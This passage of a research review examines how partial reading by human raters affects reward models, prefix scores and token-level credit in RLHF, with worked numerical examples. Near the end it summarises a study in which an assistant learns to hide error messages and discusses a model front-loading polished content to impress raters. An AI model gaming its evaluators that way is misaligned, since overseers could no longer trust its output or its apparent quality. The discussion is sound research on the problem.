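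High accuracy on new pairs therefore proves that the openings contain at least that much information, but a model can have low accuracy even when the information is there. The near-chance figures come from ordinary reward models, which never learn to score openings, so they don't conflict with *Shallow Preference Signals*, for which Qi and colleagues trained models on openings.

Nikulkov also measured the gap between the running score and the final one. For preferred responses, the gap shrank steadily. For rejected responses, it shrank quickly at first and then slowly. He attributes this to two kinds of fault, since a false statement can show up early, but it takes longer to tell whether an answer is missing. The score often jumped at the last token, because a mistake or correction could still appear until then.

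In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut both responses in each pair from Anthropic's HH dataset to the same number of tokens and had ordinary reward models score them as if they were finished. The scores matched the label for the complete responses 57% of the time after five tokens and 60% after 50. The researchers also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judge the shortened texts, as a substitute for people. These judgments matched the reward models' scores more than 65% of the time at every length, but they matched the final label less than 65% of the time at 50 tokens, so the judges often preferred the opening of the losing response.

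A small study reports a much stronger correlation between early and final scores. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) generated responses to 50 HH prompts in blocks of 32 tokens, up to 128 tokens, and scored them after each block. The correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's tau, which compares only the order of the scores, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. If there were no ties, that means two responses were in their final order 71% of the time after one block and 92% after three.

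These correlations are high partly because the same reward model produced both scores, and after three blocks it had scored at least three-quarters of the final text. If the calculation pooled responses to different prompts, some of the correlation could also come from prompts that tend to get high or low scores whatever the response. The study shows that a reward model's score changes little near the end of a short response, but it doesn't compare those scores with human preferences.

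### Where the labels came from

Most of the preference labels in the Skywork data came from AI models rather than human raters, so they can't be used to study when raters decide. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of the dataset's 81,973 pairs. A reward model called ArmoRM determined 59,539 of the labels (73%). It scored five AI responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the "preferred" and "rejected" ones. GPT-4 labelled another 8,504 pairs (10%).

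The preferences in the remaining 13,930 pairs (17%) come from human labels, but no one chose between the two responses. For 6,709 of these pairs, people labeled whether the prompt was harmful and whether each response was a refusal. Liu and colleagues then counted the refusal as preferred if the prompt was harmful, and the other response as preferred if it was harmless. For the other 7,221, people had scored the responses for helpfulness, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. These counts are for the first release, but Qi and colleagues and Nikulkov used a revised version.

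Only a small part of the Skywork preferences are human-annotated, although *Shallow Preference Signals* describes them that way. Nikulkov's 88.9% therefore mainly measures how well one reward model can predict another's preferences. The task is also easier than usual because it compares the best and worst of five responses, which should differ more than two picked at random.

UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. The RLHFlow data is a mixture, and Liu and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced more than half of the labels in a larger mixture from the same developers.

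SHP infers human preferences from Reddit votes. According to Stanford, which released the dataset, each pair consists of two comments on the same post, and the preferred comment is the one that scored higher despite being posted later and having less time to collect votes. Voters didn't have to compare the two comments, or even read both. They could also see the current scores, and people tend to add votes to comments that already have many. SHP is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to AI writing, but it can't show when a rater forms a preference, because its labels come from vote totals rather than individual decisions.

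HH is closer to the raters' task, since Stanford's description lists its labels as individual human preferences. De Langis and colleagues also took their comparisons from it. Nikulkov trained and tested his method separately on three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Main source of labels | Accuracy half-way | Accuracy at the end | Share of the gain over guessing that comes by half-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
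| HH | Individual people | 66.1% | 72.5% | 72% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 76.1% | 81.9% | 82% |
| Skywork | ArmoRM | 84.6% | 92.1% | 82% |

For HH, the model was 16.1 points better than guessing at the half-way point and 22.5 points better at the end, so it had 72% of its final advantage over guessing by half-way. This is probably the most relevant result for human raters. The share is well below 88.9%, but the datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their labels, so the difference may have nothing to do with human raters.

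### Why a predictable label doesn't require an early decision

Consider a purely holistic rater who gives the first and second halves of the responses equal weight. Let $d_1$ be how much better A's first half is than B's, and $d_2$ the same for the second halves. The rater chooses A if $d_1 + d_2$ is positive. If the two gaps vary equally, follow a joint bell curve centred on zero and have a correlation of $\rho$, the first halves alone point to the winner with probability

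$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

| Correlation between the two gaps | How often the better first half belongs to the winner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 90% |

Even when the two halves of a response are unrelated, the first half predicts the rater's choice 75% of the time, because it is half of what the rater judges. If the halves have a correlation of 0.8, it predicts the choice 90% of the time, about the same as Nikulkov's best result. Accuracy that high could therefore occur even if raters never make up their minds early.

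The two halves of a real response are probably related, because a writer who understands the question in the first paragraph usually still understands it in the fourth. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found signs of this in 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They cut both responses at various points, had language models complete the openings several times, and scored the results with ArmoRM. Openings from preferred responses led to better completions on average. The gap appeared early and grew more slowly as the openings got longer. In a separate test, they cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and had a model complete it. The ranking stayed the same in 91.4–98.5% of cases, depending on the data. No people judged these texts, so the results show whether quality, as measured by ArmoRM,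 persists through a response, not how people read it.

Choosing a good opening also seems to improve the rest of a response. Quamar and colleagues generated several candidates for each block of text and kept the one with the highest score. For seven of eight language models, trying more candidates for the early blocks than for the late ones produced better responses to HH prompts on average, as judged by GPT-4.1.

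A model can also predict the label from an opening that contains little evidence about the quality of the advice. A refusal is recognisable from "I'm sorry, but", and a heading or a numbered list may identify the kind of model that wrote the response. Qi and colleagues and Nikulkov both used a percentage of each response, so the first halves of a 400-token response and a 200-token response would have 200 and 100 tokens. If longer responses win more often, a model can use this difference in length to predict the label, although the difference depends on where the complete responses end.

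Models can even predict labels from text that no rater read in that form. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a reward model's choices matched the human labels 61.4% of the time when it was given HH responses with the most common tokens deleted.

Poor predictions from the opening don't show that raters decide late, just as good predictions don't show that they decide early. For example, a rater who can't stand exclamation marks might reject a response at "Sorry to hear that!" and never reconsider, but a model trained on thousands of other people's labels would have little chance of predicting that from the opening.

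The results show that early commitment would often be hard to notice. If the better opening usually belongs to the better response, a rater who stops halfway will usually give the same label as one who reads everything.

### Pairs whose quality reverses half-way

Early and late deciders should disagree when the response with the better opening has the worse ending. Existing datasets contain some pairs like this, and the HH results hint at how people label them. Nikulkov's model was right 6.4 percentage points more often at the end than half-way. So when its half-way and final scores favoured different responses, the human label must have matched the final score more often than the half-way one. If the two scores disagreed on 20% of pairs, for example, the labels would have matched the final score in 66% of those.

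This is mild evidence that endings affect human labels. But a rater could have noticed in the first paragraph that a response was condescending, while the model could detect it only after three more paragraphs in the same tone. The ending would then improve the model's prediction without influencing the rater.

Researchers could avoid this problem by writing the pairs themselves. Response A would start well and end badly, response B would start badly and end well, and the endings would differ more in quality than the openings. In the basil example, A could first explain how to check the soil, then recommend giving the plant a cup of water a day and keeping it in a dark cupboard. B could open with three sentences of padding, then give complete and correct advice. A reward model trained on prefixes should favour A halfway through and B at the end, which would confirm that the openings contain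 a misleading signal of the usual kind.

Three groups of people would then judge the pairs. One would see only the openings. Another would read everything and answer a question about each ending before choosing, to make sure they had read it. The third would do the ordinary rating task. Suppose 80% of the first group choose A and 80% of the second choose B. If a share $c$ of the ordinary raters commit on the basis of the openings, and the rest judge like the second group, the proportion who choose B should be

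$$0.8\,(1-c) + 0.2\,c = 0.8 - 0.6\,c$$

If 80% of the ordinary raters choose B, there is no sign of early commitment. If 65% do, up to a quarter of them may have committed early, and if 50% do, up to half. These are upper limits because raters who read the endings but gave them too little weight would also choose A more often. The question about the endings could also make the second group pay unusual attention to them, which would make the ordinary raters look hastier than they are.

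The researchers would also need to record the order of reading. Someone who reads all of B before starting A already knows about B's strong ending when they reach A's opening, so they never compare the two openings alone. With mouse-reveal reading, the researchers could identify these raters and those who never reached the endings. The study should also mix the reversed pairs with ordinary ones, because raters who notice that every good opening leads to a bad ending will soon start reading the endings first.

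## What reward models assume about unfinished responses

A model can predict the label from half a response even if no rater ever preferred that half. Developers still want scores for unfinished responses, either to steer a language model as it writes or to work out which part of a response led to its final score. Their methods rest on four claims that are easy to confuse. In the table, $y_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the $K$-token response $y$, and $r$ is a reward model's score.

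| Claim | Formula | What it implies about raters |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | $r(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ r(y_{\le k}) - r(y_{\le k-1}) \right]$ | Nothing |
| Prefix value | $r(y_{\le k}) = E\left[ r(y) \mid y_{\le k} \right]$ | Nothing about their opinion partway through |
| Label inheritance | If $A \succ B$, then $A_{\le k} \succ B_{\le k}$ for every $k$ | They would choose the same side if both texts stopped early |
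| Additive preference | $P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left( \sum_t u(a_t) - \sum_t u(b_t) \right)$ | Each token or sentence has a value $u$ for them, and they compare the totals |

### Any score is a sum of changes

Response C is a new answer to the question about wilting basil: "Check the soil first. Whatever you find, give the plant a cup of water every day. Keep it in a sunny spot." Suppose a reward model scores it 0.6 after the first sentence, 0.2 after the second and 0.3 at the end. Starting from zero, the changes are +0.6, −0.4 and +0.1, which add up to 0.3.

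The changes in score from one token to the next would add up to the final score whatever the earlier scores were, because each earlier score is added once and subtracted once. Nikulkov uses these changes to measure how each token affects the score. A developer could break down the number of commas in a response the same way. The changes describe how the score moves, but they aren't evidence that a rater added anything up.

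A reward model's scores for unfinished responses can help find errors. Nikulkov scored a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers that had 10 where 8 should be. The score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as the later numbers were right. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", the answer "It is Rome" lost points at "It is" and gained them at "Rome". Nikulkov takes the drop as a sign that the reward model gives direct answers higher scores, though a human rater who had read only "It is" would hardly have an opinion yet.

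### What the label leaves open

Suppose a rater prefers response C to response D, which reads "Sorry to hear that! Basil likes sun and a pot that drains well. Put it in the fridge until it recovers." The reward model gives D a final score of −0.5. Here are two possible sets of scores for C.

| Place in response C | Set 1 | Change | Set 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first sentence | 0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
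| After the second sentence | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| End | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.3 | +0.3 |

In both sets, C finishes 0.8 ahead of D, so the Bradley-Terry model gives C a 69% chance of winning and the training penalty is 0.37. Because the label and penalty are the same for both sets, ordinary training gives no reason to favour either.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in the first theorem of *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give a prefix any score. This is because the penalty contains only final scores, and many different sets of token rewards add up to the same final score.

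This affects methods that use a reward model to guide writing, such as ARGS, which adds a multiple of the prefix's score to the log-probability of each candidate next token. With scores like those in set 2, ARGS would add zero to every candidate until the last token, so the language model would write without guidance until then.

The theorem concerns what training determines, so a real reward model's prefix scores are not necessarily random. The same network scores prefixes and complete responses, so some of what it learns about complete responses may carry over to prefixes. Xie and colleagues found that ordinary reward models ranked prefixes slightly better than chance.

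### Prefix value as a forecast

A prefix score can be defined as a forecast of the finished response's score. Suppose responses that begin "Check the soil first" end with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 or 1.1, all equally often. The value of that opening is their average, 0.6. If only the responses scoring 0.1 or 0.3 continue with the advice about a daily cup of water, the value falls to 0.2 after that sentence. Response C then ends at 0.3, slightly better than expected.

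Nikulkov trains a reward model to make such forecasts by adding two terms to the usual penalty. He calls them lookahead consistency and smoothness:

$$L_{\text{LA}} = \sum_{k<K} \left( r(y_{\le k}) - \text{SG}[r(y)] \right)^2$$

$$L_{\text{sm}} = \sum_{k<K} \left( r(y_{\le k}) - \text{SG}[r(y_{\le k+1})] \right)^2$$

The lookahead term compares each prefix's score with the final score, and the smoothness term compares it with the next score. SG stands for "stop-gradient", which means training treats the number in brackets as a fixed target and adjusts only the earlier score.

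If response C were the only training example, a score of 0.3 throughout would be best under both terms. The model forecasts 0.6 because other responses share C's opening, and it must give that opening the same score in all of them. Over the four possible endings, a score of 0.3 has an average squared error of 0.26, while 0.6 has 0.17, the lowest possible. Nikulkov proves that, in general, the expected final score minimises the lookahead term. He also proves that the smoothness term leads to the same answer if each score is fitted to the next one, working backwards from the end. Real openings seldom repeat exactly, so the model has to generalise from similar ones.

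Giving the extra terms too much weight can make the final scores less accurate. In tests with the lookahead term alone, accuracy on complete responses fell from 92.7% at a weight of 0.01 to 72.8% at a weight of 1. Nikulkov writes that fixing the target limits this damage, but his results mostly show the opposite. At a weight of 1, for example, accuracy was 83.8% without a fixed target.

The lookahead and smoothness terms both have counterparts in reinforcement learning, where a value function estimates the total reward still to come from a given point. RLHF usually gives the whole reward at the end of the response, so if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the value of a prefix is the expected final score. The lookahead term corresponds to Monte Carlo learning, which compares an estimate with the eventual result, and the smoothness term to temporal-difference learning, which compares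 it with the next estimate. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, normally trains a separate value model. When Nikulkov used one reward model both to score responses and to estimate value, without training it further, peak memory use fell by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with similar results on a validation set.

### Why a forecast isn't an opinion of the prefix

Nikulkov points out that a prefix's value, meaning its expected outcome, is different from the quality of the prefix itself. The opening "Suppose there is a largest prime number" may have a high value because a correct proof usually follows it, and "Sorry to hear that!" may have a low value because poor advice usually follows it.

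The value also depends on where the rest of the response comes from. In Nikulkov's reward-model training, the continuations come from the dataset, but during reinforcement learning they come from a language model that keeps changing. If a better model finished the responses that begin "Check the soil first", the value of that opening might rise from 0.6 to 0.9 even though its wording stayed the same. Rashid and colleagues note that a related method, which learns prefix scores from one language model's continuations, needs retraining for each new model. A rater may also have expectations about how a response will continue, but they come from the rater's own experience with chatbots.

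Nikulkov tested whether his scores were true expected values. Early scores were too low for the preferred responses and too high for the rejected ones. This pattern alone doesn't show that the scores were wrong, since even correct expected values would look too low for responses that later won. In the example, 0.6 is too low for the two good endings and too high for the two bad ones.

A better sign of a shortcoming is that prefixes with high scores tended to have even higher final scores, so the model could have scored those prefixes higher based on the same text. Sorting responses by whether they won would usually produce the opposite pattern. Nikulkov concludes that the scores are only approximately expected values.

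### Label inheritance

Rashid and colleagues chose another way to give prefix scores a meaning, which was to train on prefixes directly. For each length $i$, they apply the usual penalty to the first $i$ tokens of the preferred response $y^w$ and the rejected response $y^l$:

$$L^i = -\log \sigma\left( r(y^w_{\le i}) - r(y^l_{\le i}) \right)$$

Every prefix of the preferred response is thus treated as preferred too. The researchers acknowledge that people find unfinished texts hard to compare and that most datasets contain no such comparisons. They therefore offer a weaker interpretation, in which a winning prefix is only the beginning of a response that won.

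The difference matters for responses C and D. Suppose that after two sentences D has a value of 0.4 and C has a value of 0.2. By then, D has given sound advice and hasn't yet mentioned the fridge. A rater who stopped there might well prefer D, but the inherited label favours C.

Training combines many such labels, and Rashid and colleagues' second result, a lemma, describes what they should estimate. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the scores of two prefixes $p$ and $q$ would satisfy

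$$\sigma\left( r(p) - r(q) \right) = P(\text{a response that begins with } p \text{ beats one that begins with } q)$$

If responses that begin like C beat those that begin like D in 40% of comparisons, C's prefix score minus D's should settle at $\ln(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$. The model would then correctly score D's opening higher, even though C won this particular comparison. On this interpretation, a model trained on inherited labels estimates which opening is more likely to lead to a win, and raters needn't have preferred either opening.

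The proof assumes that a flexible model can match every win rate exactly, which isn't always possible. Suppose a response can begin with one of three openings, P, Q or R. Responses that begin with P always get a final score of 0, those that begin with R always get 2, and those that begin with Q get either 4 or −4, equally often. If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly for the complete responses, the win rates are as follows.

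| Comparison | Win rate of the first opening |
|---|---|
| Q against P | 50% |
| R against P | 88% |
| R against Q | 56% |

To match the first row, P and Q must have the same score. But then R would beat both equally often, and it doesn't. No set of scores fits all three rows, so the lemma is at best an approximation when some openings have much less predictable endings than others.

The scores at different lengths also have no common scale. The penalty compares only prefixes of the same length, so adding 5 to the score of every ten-token prefix would leave the penalty unchanged. The change in score from the tenth token to the eleventh therefore may not reflect anything about the eleventh token.

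In Rashid and colleagues' experiments, training on prefixes clearly improved guided writing of summaries. Their method averaged 2.36 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.57 for ARGS. In dialogue, the averages of −0.88 and −0.97 did not differ significantly.

### How often inherited labels are wrong

Xie and colleagues state label inheritance as a strict condition, which they call score consistency. If one complete response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes must score at least as high as the other's matching prefix. They prove that a reward model with this property can guide a language model to the highest-scoring response one token at a time.

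Under this condition, though, prefixes can rarely differ in score. Suppose responses that begin "Check the soil first" can end with a score of 1.1 or 0.1, and a response with a different prefix of the same length ends with 0.5. The soil prefix must score at least as high as the other because 1.1 is higher than 0.5, and no higher because 0.5 is higher than 0.1, so the two tie. Any two prefixes tie unless every ending of one scores higher than every ending of the other, and a model can't use the scores to choose between tied prefixes as it writes.

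Xie and colleagues also found signs that inherited labels are often wrong about the prefixes themselves. AI judges standing in for people agreed with the inherited label less than 45% of the time after five tokens, although five tokens give anyone little to judge. The researchers then filtered out prefix pairs that a second reward model ranked differently from the inherited label. Results were generally worse without this filter, and in one example a recipe for scrambled eggs ended "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." Even with the filter, the trained models' prefix scores matched the inherited labels in only about 65% of pairs at 50 tokens.

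Xiao and colleagues rely on a milder form of inheritance. They cut the longer response to the length of the shorter one and keep the label. In their formula, the comparison between two prefixes depends on the reward so far, $G$, plus the expected value of what follows, $V$:

$$P(A_{\le k} \succ B_{\le k}) = \sigma\left( (G_A + V_A) - (G_B + V_B) \right)$$

Xiao and colleagues can't calculate $V$ in practice, so they reuse the original label, since cutting the responses short rarely changed the ranking in their tests. On the dataset where the ranking stayed the same in 93.8% of pairs, the method lowered the trained model's win rate on a benchmark by 2.8 percentage points. On two others, where it stayed the same in 98.5% and 98.9% of pairs, the win rate rose by 2.0 and 2.9 points. A few wrong labels may be enough to cancel the benefit, but the datasets also differed in the quality gap between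 paired responses. They warn that the method may not suit tasks such as mathematics, where the deciding part can come at the end.

In a very small test, Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of summaries, described as human-written. They cut a quarter of the pairs to 25% of their length, a quarter to 50% and a quarter to 75%, and left the rest complete. Two people chose the summary in each pair that looked more promising to complete. Excluding ties, an ordinary reward model's choices matched theirs on 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened pairs, respectively, and on 80% of the complete ones.

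These figures are very uncertain because there were only about ten pairs at each length. They are consistent with the theorem that ordinary training doesn't determine prefix scores, but they don't test label inheritance, because the researchers didn't report whether the choices matched the labels for the complete summaries. The question also asked for a forecast, so people's answers might not match the summaries they preferred so far.

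### Preferences as sums of token rewards

The fourth claim, additive preference, rules nothing out if the value of a sentence may depend on everything before it, because the changes in any prefix score will then satisfy the formula. The claim is very strong if each sentence has a fixed value, because "Keep it in a sunny spot" must then add the same amount to every response, including one that has already given that advice.

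Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes a sum of this kind seem natural. It trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Instead, it scores a response by how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

$$r(y) = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

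Here $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles a token's probability, that token contributes about 0.07. Xiao and colleagues build on a 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues that treats each of these terms as the reward for one token.

These token rewards don't record which words a rater liked. They follow from the scores of complete responses and the rule that the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. In a perfectly trained model, each token's reward is the change in

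$$V(y_{\le k}) = \beta \log E_{\text{ref}}\left[ e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le k} \right]$$

where the average is over the original model's continuations. This is a forecast much like prefix value, except that it gives extra weight to good outcomes. If an opening leads equally often to final scores of 0 and 2, its prefix value is 1, but with $\beta = 1$ this forecast is 1.43. A token can therefore have a negative reward just because it makes a very good ending less likely.

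Later methods change how much each token counts. Xiao and colleagues describe a 2025 method, D²PO, that reduces the weight by 2% with every token, so tokens after the 200th count for less than 2% as much as the first. The usual argument for emphasising early tokens is that a language model's early mistakes affect everything it writes afterwards. That argument doesn't depend on primacy, the tendency of readers to give more weight to what they read first, although the weighting resembles it.

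### Comparing responses token by token

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, argue that several earlier token-level methods still model a preference between complete responses and only spread it over the tokens. They instead assume a Bradley-Terry comparison at every step:

$$P(a_t \succ b_t) = \sigma\left( S(A_{<t}, a_t) - S(B_{<t}, b_t) \right)$$

The score $S$ measures how good it is to write a token after a given prefix. In one version, $S$ is the total reward expected after writing the token. In the other, it is how much better the token is than the average choice at that point. Because the two responses have different prefixes, the method includes a correction to avoid crediting the latest token with an advantage gained earlier.

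Nguyen and colleagues then define the preference between two prefixes as the product of the preferences at each step. This product is hard to interpret as a rater's preference and makes more sense as the chance that A wins every step. If each of A's tokens has a 90% chance of beating B's, the product is 35% after ten tokens and practically zero after 100, even though A was favored at every step. If each step is 50/50, the product after two tokens is 25% for A and 25% for B, which leaves half the probability unaccounted for.

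On six benchmarks, the method's better version averaged 60.95 with Mistral 7B and 70.50 with Llama 3 8B, compared with 59.30 and 66.24 for DPO. But these scores aren't evidence that people have preferences about individual tokens, because the labels came from GPT-4 and the reward model ArmoRM and applied to complete responses. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that simply splitting a preference into steps could favour choices that look good locally but make the whole response worse.

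### Dividing the credit between sentences

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that sentences are a better unit than tokens. It says raters typically judge responses by sentences or units of meaning, for instance by whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate. This is plausible, and readers do sometimes react to a single statement, but the paper gives no data on how raters read.

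Their method replaces each sentence with alternatives and measures how the reward model's score for the whole response changes. From these changes it calculates a positive weight $u_i$ for each sentence, and divides the total score $R$ in proportion:

$$r_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j} R$$

It then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, again in positive proportions. The formula ensures that the parts add up to the total.

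Since all the weights are positive, every sentence gets credit if the total is positive and blame if it is negative. Suppose the weights for response C are 50%, 20% and 30%. The sentences would get 0.15, 0.06 and 0.09, so the bad advice about a daily cup of water would earn a small reward. The changes in prefix value were +0.6, −0.4 and +0.1, which also add up to 0.3 but give the bad advice a negative score.

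Chen and colleagues designed the method mainly to make training stable. They argue that a noisy label for a whole response can't support very detailed credit, and that dividing it too finely can amplify the noise. In their experiments, training under aggressive settings was more prone to early instability when rewards were adjusted only at the token level than when they were divided by sentence. This stability is a reason to divide rewards by sentence in training, whether or not raters judge one sentence at a time.

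### Why training can do without token rewards

Developers may not need to divide a response's score among its tokens. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that a score for the whole response is enough to train each token in the right direction on average, even if nobody knows the token rewards.

Suppose a language model has earned 5 points so far and has to choose between two possible last tokens. It picks each half the time. The first earns 1 point and the second earns 0. A standard learning rule multiplies the reward by +0.5 if the model picks the first token and by −0.5 if it picks the second. A positive result makes the first token more likely.

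| Reward used | Result if it picks the first token | Result if it picks the second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token's own reward | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 × (−0.5) = 0 | 0.25 |
| The whole response's score | 6 × 0.5 = 3 | 5 × (−0.5) = −2.5 | 0.25 |

The averages are the same because the 5 points were certain whichever token came next. But individual results vary much more when the model uses the whole score, so it needs more examples to learn reliably.

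The theorem assumes that a response's score is the sum of its token rewards. This is a weak assumption, because any prefix score can be turned into such a sum by treating the change in score at each token as that token's reward. The proof therefore works whether raters judge incrementally, judge holistically or commit early, so it isn't evidence for any of these.

He et al. make one remark about readers, that people can grasp the core idea of a response after reading 80% of the words. They offer no data to support this, and a rater can understand the main idea without having decided which response is better.

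To reduce the noise, He and colleagues recommend subtracting the score expected before a token from the score expected after it, which gives the change in prefix value. Their proposed algorithm estimates these values by having the language model complete the response several times from selected points. Estimates from before and after the second sentence of response C should show a drop of about 0.4, and training on that drop should make the model less likely to give the advice about a daily cup of water. Neither estimate would require a rater to judge an unfinished response, although the reward model that scores the completions could still have been trained on raters' labels.

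## What raters' reading habits do to reward models

A reward model can score several completions of an unfinished response, so nobody has to judge the unfinished text. But the model is trained on raters' labels, which depend on how the raters read. Raters may leave endings unread, give extra weight to early or late passages, or read less of one response because of what the other contains. The examples below use the Bradley-Terry model and invented numbers to show how each habit would affect the scores. Nobody knows how often raters have these habits as strongly as the examples assume.

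### Unread endings

De Langis and colleagues found that raters skip more words near the ends of responses. Suppose raters compare two long responses, A and B. A's first half is 0.5 points better than B's, but B's second half is 1.5 points better than A's. A rater who reads everything puts B ahead by 1 point and picks A 27% of the time. A rater who stops halfway, and treats the unread halves as equal, picks A 62% of the time. If only 40% of raters read the second halves and the rest stop halfway, A wins 0.4 × 27% + 0.6 × 62% = 48% of comparisons.

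The reward model processes both responses in full and has no record of which parts each rater read, so it learns a score gap that fits the 48%.

| Share of raters who read the second halves | A's win rate | Learned score of A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | −1.00 |
| 80% | 34% | −0.66 |
| 60% | 41% | −0.36 |
| 40% | 48% | −0.08 |
| 20% | 55% | +0.21 |

At 40%, the model learns a near tie. Below about 35%, it ranks the two responses in the wrong order.

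Training on these scores only weakly rewards a language model for better endings. Suppose two drafts have the same opening, but one has an ending that is 1.5 points better. If 40% of raters read that far, the better draft wins 63% of the time and its learned score is only 0.52 points higher. An equally large improvement to the opening would still raise the score by the full 1.5 points. Raters who never reach the endings split evenly between the drafts, so even a perfect ending can't win more than 70% of comparisons, which corresponds to 0.85 points. For the same reason, a dangerous last sentence can't lower the score by more than 0.85 points.

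These figures depend on why raters stop. If they stop only when one response is so far ahead that no plausible ending could change their minds, the labels lose very little accuracy. If they assume that the unread half is much like the half they read, the damage is worse, because the 60% who stop would put A ahead by a full point and A would win 55% of comparisons instead of 48%.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed a similar problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a rater observes only part of what an AI system did and forms a belief about the rest, so ordinary RLHF favours whatever looks best to the rater. In one example, an assistant installing software can hide its error messages, and training teaches it to do so if raters take the absence of errors as a good sign. The researchers prove a result for cases where the same events always look the same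 to the rater. If training in such a case leads to worse behaviour than full observation would, the system makes its work look better than it is, spends effort on making a good impression at the expense of the task, or does both. A language model could do something similar by polishing its openings and leaving weak material until the end. However, no rater can see the hidden error messages, whereas some raters do read endings, so their labels still contain information about the endings.

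### The same content in a different order

Suppose a response contains a good passage worth 2 points and a poor one worth −1. A rater who weighs them equally gives the response 1 point in either order. A rater with a primacy effect might count the second passage at half its value, giving the response 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points if the good passage comes first and −1 + 1 = 0 if it comes second. This rater would pick the version with the good passage first 82% of the time. A rater who halves the first passage instead would have the opposite preference, and equal numbers of both kinds of rater would produce a tie.

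A reward model can easily learn this pattern because it processes the words in order. The language model could then gain 1.5 points by moving its best passage to the top, without improving the content.

People may want responses that open well. A direct answer in the first line helps readers in a hurry, and some explanations only make sense in one order. But raters might also favour the good opening because they are tired by the time they reach the second passage. Preference labels alone don't show which reason applies, and neither did the scores in Gardiner's essay experiment.

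### When one response affects how much people read of the other

A rater may give up on a weak opening sooner if the other response is excellent. For example, suppose E, F and G are responses to the same prompt. E and F are short, so everyone reads them in full. E is worth 2.5 points and F is worth 1. G is long, with a weak opening worth 0 and an excellent ending worth 3. Raters read G second, and stop after its opening if the opening is worth over 2 points less than the other response. They therefore finish G when they compare it with F, but not with E.

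| Comparison | Win rate if everyone reads everything | Win rate with early stopping | Closest fit with one score per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| G against E | 62% | 8% | 19% |
| G against F | 88% | 88% | 77% |
| E against F | 82% | 82% | 93% |

No set of three scores can match the early stoppers' choices. Their choices between G and F imply that G scores 2 points above F, and their choices between E and F imply that E scores 1.5 points above F, so G should score half a point above E. But they choose E over G 92% of the time. The closest fit is off by about 11 percentage points on each comparison, and it ranks E above G even though people who read everything would slightly prefer G.

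A theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains the ranking. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but that the reward model never receives, such as who the rater was. Whether the rater finished reading is also hidden context. The theorem states that if every pair of responses is equally likely to come up, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others. Here E averages 87%, G 48% and F 15%. G would therefore score well in a dataset full of responses like F and poorly in one full of responses like E.

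Nobody has tested whether raters stop early in this way. But a label can depend on the pairing for other reasons. For example, a rater may learn something from one response that helps them notice a mistake in the other.

### What happens to the four assumptions about prefixes

Any final score is still a sum of changes, simply by arithmetic. The table shows what happens to the other three assumptions. Its last row is for a rater who reads everything before forming a single overall judgment.

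| Habit | Prefix value | Label inheritance | Additive preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving endings unread | Holds, but forecasts a score that undervalues endings | Fits better than it does for full readers | Fails: an ending worth 1.5 points adds 0.52, and one worth 3 points adds only 0.76 |
| Extra weight on early or late passages | Holds | Fits better with primacy and worse with recency | Fails if each passage has a fixed value, but holds if the value can depend on position |
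| Stopping sooner when the other response is better | Forecasts only a compromise score | Fits better than it does for full readers | Fails: G's ending is worth 3 points against F and nothing against E |
| Holistic judgment | Holds | Raters have no opinion of the prefixes | Fails if each passage has a fixed value |

Label inheritance is more accurate when raters stop early, because their labels are judgments of unfinished text. In the example of unread endings, 62% of people would prefer the first half of A, but only 27% of full readers prefer A as a whole. Full readers' labels would therefore often be wrong for the first halves, while the label of a rater who stopped halfway would be exactly right. If a developer finds that inherited labels match people's judgments of openings, the reason might be that raters aren't finishing the responses.

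A holistic rater is compatible with prefix values but not with additive preferences. Suppose a response about growing more basil first explains how to take a cutting, then how to root it. The rater gives 2 points to a response with both parts and 0 to a response with either part alone, because neither is much use without the other. If each part had a fixed value, both values would have to be 0 and yet add up to 2. A prefix value is instead a forecast of the final score. If half of the responses that start by explaining how to take a cutting go on to explain how to root it, and the rest get 0, that opening has a value of 1, even though the rater never formed an opinion of it.

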